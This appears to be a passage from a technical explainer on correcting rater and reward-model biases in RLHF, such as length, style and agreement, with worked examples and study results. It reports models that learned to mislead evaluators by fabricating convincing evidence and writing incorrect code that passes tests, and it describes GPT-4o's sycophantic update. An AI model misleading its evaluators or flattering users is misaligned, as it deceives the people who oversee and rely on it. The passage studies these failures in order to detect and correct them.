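| Yes | Yes | Raters like the cue, rightly or wrongly |
| No | Yes | The cue accompanied better responses in the training comparisons, or the reward model made an error of its own |
| No | No | The policy writes better responses when it uses the cue |

### When training makes errors harder to see

Optimisation makes a cue such as length easier to notice, but it might also teach a policy to hide its mistakes. An early experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) appeared to show this. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then judged the outputs on 250 questions from each task, with three minutes per story question and ten per program. Both tasks had correct answers.

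Two of the three rewards came from models trained on human judgements. The third rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how people check programs. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
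| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and the trained programming model wrote tangled, incorrect code that passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs could be fooled in the same way.

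Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code, and *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports the serious problems they found. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded good.

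They repeated the training for the first row of the table with a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories as before but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two versions, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also lost text.

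The original researchers defend the design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They say that such cuts are common in training software and that withholding the story imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented the training as standard practice.

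The critics have the better case about ordinary training, at least for the story questions. But the flawed version resembles cases where raters can't check what they are judging, such as when they compare summaries of a drug trial without reading the trial report. If a reward depends only on how convincing a response sounds, training can make wrong responses more convincing. Reading the winners of a best-of-N test might not reveal the problem then, and the auditor would need someone who has read the source.

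### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to excessive weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

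The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Like preference comparisons, these clicks can carry a shared bias, and they come from people judging answers to their own prompts, who may especially favor agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. This is an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the new reward, so how much the clicks contributed remains uncertain.

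The checks before launch mostly looked good. Automated tests of the model's behaviour showed no problems, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. The company judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so a model that had learned to please the people giving it would tend to pass. Held-out accuracy has the same weakness.

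Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and feedback, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

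The fault became apparent from the trained model's behaviour in wide use. OpenAI could compare that behaviour with its published guidelines, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. Without those guidelines, the favourable ratings could have been mistaken for evidence that users were getting what they wanted. The size of the change presumably also made the fault easier to notice, and a model that had become only slightly more agreeable might have stayed in service.

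OpenAI could have run a best-of-N test on the combined reward before the launch to check for growing agreement. Testing the click signal alone might not have been enough, since OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

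## Correcting a bias whose size is unknown

Developers often have to train a model before anyone has settled how much a suspected cue should count. Suppose raters favour long answers by 0.8 in log-odds over short ones that are otherwise equally good. Training on the unchanged votes gives length a reward of 0.8, which is right only if the raters have no bias. Subtracting the full 0.8 removes that reward, which is right only if readers gain nothing from length. A partial correction of 0.3 leaves a reward of 0.5. All of these choices fit the votes equally well, as the section on comparisons showed, so developers have to justify the amount they subtract on other grounds.

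### Training with a term for bias

Ferrara and colleagues built a training method, Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), on their equation for biased raters. Developers name a cue that software can read from a response. Training then fits the policy together with a bias term, which is either one number for all raters or a shared average plus a deviation for each rater. The method predicts each vote from the policy's preference plus the bias, and developers discard the bias term when training ends.

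The bias term changes how much the policy learns from each comparison. DPO gives more weight to votes that are less likely under the current policy. Suppose a long and a short response are equally likely to win the vote under that policy, and the estimated bias towards length is 0.8. The bias term makes a vote for the long response more likely, so its weight falls from 0.50 to 0.31. The weight of a vote for the short one rises to 0.69. Pairs of equal length keep their usual weights.

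In a first test, the researchers signed the responses in a public dataset with names associated with women or men and with Black or white people. The sixty simulated raters voted on these responses, with planted biases averaging about 1.0 in log-odds for each cue. The table shows the probability that the policy signs with a name from the favoured group.

| Model size and favoured names | Before preference training | Ordinary DPO | BA-DPO | Share of DPO's shift removed |
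|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, women's names | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 89% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, Black names | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 81% |
| 8 billion parameters, women's names | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 95% |
| 8 billion parameters, Black names | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 93% |

A reward model scored the answers without their signatures and rated the two methods about equally, so the correction did not visibly reduce answer quality.

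The second test used 30,847 judgements by real people, the 227 raters of MultiPref. A response counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Ordinary DPO lengthened the small model's answers by 96 tokens and the larger model's by 68, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in both. Nobody knows how much of the raters' preference for longer responses was bias, so we can't tell from this result whether removing half was too little or too much.

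The size of the correction also depends on technical settings. The votes are consistent with any split of the shared lean between the policy and the bias term, so the split depends on which of the two learns faster. Ferrara and colleagues start the bias term at zero and give it a much higher learning rate, so it absorbs most of the lean first. When they gave each MultiPref rater a separate number with no shared average, those numbers changed more slowly during training and the method removed only 17% of the lengthening. In the test with names, raising the policy's learning rate fourfold in one version of the small model cut the share removed from 93% to 72% for women's names and from 84% to 55% for Black names, although the estimated bias towards women's names hardly changed. The percentages therefore reflect the training setup and don't measure how much of the lean was bias.

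### Keeping the old rate or setting a new one

By default, BA-DPO keeps the cue about as common as it was before preference training. This is reasonable if the starting model was unbiased, but any bias it did have will remain. In the MultiPref experiment, the starting model may already have learned some of the raters' taste for length. The researchers had trained it on the responses that most raters chose, and raters chose the longer response in 73% of the judgements where lengths clearly differed. In the test with names, the researchers avoided this problem by signing the starting model's training examples at random.

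The alternative is to choose a target rate. The reward that a developer has to add for the cue is

β × (log-odds of the target rate − log-odds of the current rate)

With β at 0.1, lowering a policy's rate of women's names from 97% to 50% takes a reward of about −0.34. Ferrara and colleagues tried this on the small model after ordinary DPO, using only the model's own answers with swapped signatures and no votes. The calculated penalty lowered the rates to 74% for women's names and 75% for Black names. After they increased the penalty to make up for the shortfall, the rates averaged 50% and 47% over three runs.

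Many people would accept 50% as a fair rate for women's names, but length and formatting have no obvious fair rate, and as Ferrara and colleagues stress, the labels can't provide one.

### Cues that nobody declared

BA-DPO corrects only the cues the user declares. When Ferrara and colleagues declared women's names but not Black names, the policy still signed with Black names 99% of the time, and the correction for women's names removed only 28% of the shift instead of 89%. The undeclared bias pushed the policy towards the names of Black women, which made women's names more common too. This was a single run, but the mechanism should apply whenever two cues tend to occur together, as length and headings do.

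Correcting a bias toward one cue can also worsen the bias toward another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on a reward model's scores, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

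Lamparth and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the length penalty, which discourages hedges because they add words, and to reward models' tendency to score confident text higher. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

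### Stopping agreement from growing

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction that doesn't require an estimate of the raters' bias. It requires that the policy not agree with users' false beliefs more often after training than before. Among all policies that meet this requirement, the method selects the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

The researchers prove that this amounts to subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of every response that agrees with the false belief. Using the earlier notation, in which a response's weight is e^(score/β), the penalty is

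β × log(average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of correcting responses)

or zero if this is negative. In the earlier example with a few excellent corrections, ordinary training at β = 1 raised agreement from 50% to 58%. A penalty of 0.33 holds it at 50% and leaves the relative odds among the agreeing responses, and among the correcting ones, as ordinary training would have set them. With β = 0.5, agreement fell without any help, and the penalty is zero.

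Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average, though agreement may rise on some prompts and fall on others. Both versions treat the starting model's level of agreement as acceptable, which is again a choice about how much agreement to allow. A model that endorsed 40% of false beliefs before training could still endorse 40% afterwards.

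The penalty also needs software that detects when a user holds a false belief and when a response endorses it. Endorsement by omission is hard to detect. Suppose half of a policy's responses agree with the user, agreeing responses score 0.2 higher than corrections, β is 0.1, and the detector misses one agreeing response in ten. A penalty based on the detector's output keeps detected agreement at 45%, but actual agreement rises from 50% to 68% because training favours the responses that the detector misses. To catch this, an auditor would need people to read responses that the detector had cleared. Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit a detector's errors, and they leave testing the penalty to future work, though an earlier experiment they cite found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling.

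### Length and style in public rankings

Public rankings of language models also correct for cues, and their results show how much depends on the correction. AlpacaEval ranks models with an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression to the judge's preferences:

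log-odds of preferring the model = difference in model strength + φ × tanh(scaled difference in length) + adjustment for the instruction

The number φ measures how strongly length influences the judge's assessment of this model. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference in length counts little more than a large one. To get the length-controlled result, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate how often the model would win.

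| Model | Average length relative to baseline | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Snorkel's version of Mistral | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

The adjustment made the ranking harder to manipulate. Asking the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its adjusted win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. However, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length still moved another model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

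Dubois and colleagues also found that the adjustment raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the AI judge had valued length more than people do, though people may overvalue it too.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who operate the platform, later adjusted for style in the human votes. They added the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley-Terry regression. They divided each difference by the two responses' total, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a much larger gap than 500 against 520. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

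However, style can be part of quality. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes a response both longer and better. If the regression attributes that improvement to length, the adjustment removes it from the model's score. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case by cutting most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and leaving only its best ones whole. The regression attributed the cut answers' losses to their length, so the adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

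One correction may not suit every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company stopped adjusting its search ranking for style in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search. In May 2026 it added corrections for two other biases, towards the response on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Correcting for position is easy to defend because position has no value to the user. The case for correcting for company is less clear, since a model from the same company might continue the conversation more smoothly.

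### A sensitivity report

An auditor who can't determine the size of a bias can still report which conclusions depend on it. Suppose a reward model scores a long response 2.3 and a short one 1.6. The long response leads by 0.7, so correcting for the shared bias towards length reverses the order if that bias exceeds 0.7. To produce a *sensitivity report*, the auditor repeats this calculation for every pair and gives the share of decisions that stay the same under each assumed bias.

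In the following invented dataset, 60% of pairs contain a long and a short response. The long response leads by an average of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

| Assumed shared bias towards length | Long response preferred in mixed pairs | Decisions that survive in mixed pairs | Decisions that survive in all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (raters undervalue length) | 84% | 91% | 94% |
| 0 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
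| 0.4 | 63% | 88% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| 1.2 | 37% | 62% | 77% |
| 1.6 | 25% | 50% | 70% |

The tests in earlier sections can narrow the range. Suppose that, on matched pairs, hurried raters favour length by 0.8 and careful raters by 0.3. If extra length does readers no harm and careful raters aren't biased against it, the hurried raters' bias lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The pair with a lead of 0.7 is then still undecided. Only about 6% of all pairs have a lead in this range, so the auditor could either ask experts to check them or leave them out of training.

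The report should also cover the trained policy, which is far more sensitive to the assumed bias than the individual decisions are. Raising the assumed bias from 0.7 to 0.8 reverses only 2% of the decisions in this dataset, but at β = 0.1 it moves the ideal policy from 73% long answers to 50%. If undercorrecting and overcorrecting are equally harmful, the developer might subtract 0.65, the middle of the range from 0.5 to 0.8. The reward for length would then be off by at most 0.15, but this could still change the odds of a long answer by a factor of 4.5. Raising β to 0.5 would reduce that factor to 1.35, but would also limit what the policy learns about quality.

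The same approach works for rankings. The raw AlpacaEval results give length full credit, and the length-controlled results give it none. The baseline model beats Claude 3 Opus in both, so that result doesn't depend on how much correction is applied. Snorkel's model beats Claude 3 Opus in the raw ranking but loses in the length-controlled one. Interpolating between the raw and length-controlled log-odds puts the reversal at a little over a third of the full correction. Snorkel's model should therefore rank higher if more than about two thirds of the judge's preference for length is justified.

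These calculations assume that the bias is the same for every long response. If it is 0.4 on factual questions and 1.0 on advice, the auditor needs a separate table for each. If raters also favor headings, a long response full of headings loses its lead of 0.7 when the two biases add up to more than 0.7.

### When a correction goes too far

Overcorrecting replaces a bias towards a cue with a bias against it. Ferrara and colleagues also trained the small model on MultiPref with R-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts DPO for the difference in length. With the adjustment at its published strength, the average answer shrank from 295 tokens before preference training to 138 after it. A reward model rated these answers below the earlier ones. Formatting also became more common than under ordinary DPO, even though the answers were much shorter.

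An average can hide an overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that fits a curve to the relationship between reward and length and then subtracts it. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this new correlation was larger than the original. With one of the models, picking the highest-scoring of several answers to school maths problems became 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

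They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from an overcorrection or a shift to another cue, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. The proof keeps the reward model, correction and test set fixed and varies only the starting policy. The correction helps some policies and harms others because they produce different responses. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough to establish that the correction had succeeded.

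An auditor should therefore compare the outputs of a policy optimised for the original reward with those of one optimised for the corrected reward. Best-of-N sampling is a way to do this that takes little compute. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two starting policies. Where no program can check correctness, readers could say whether the shorter answers left out anything they needed.

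The split in held-out accuracy on the votes, described earlier, is a rougher warning sign. With R-DPO at its published strength, accuracy was 29% on pairs that differ in length and 47% on the others, so the policy had clearly become biased against long answers. At a quarter of that strength, the difference was only four points, and Ferrara and colleagues still read it as an inverted bias. This reading is less certain, because a policy that rightly ignores length also predicts biased votes less well. In the test with names, a policy that used both groups about equally showed a five-point difference in the same direction.

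Tasks with known answers provide a more direct test. The auditor collects pairs in which the longer response is correct and pairs in which the shorter one is, then counts the reward model's errors on each set before and after the correction. If the corrected model makes fewer errors in favour of long answers but more in favour of short ones, the developer can reduce the correction until the two kinds of error are about equally common. The four newer reward models that often scored short wrong answers above long correct ones would have failed this test.
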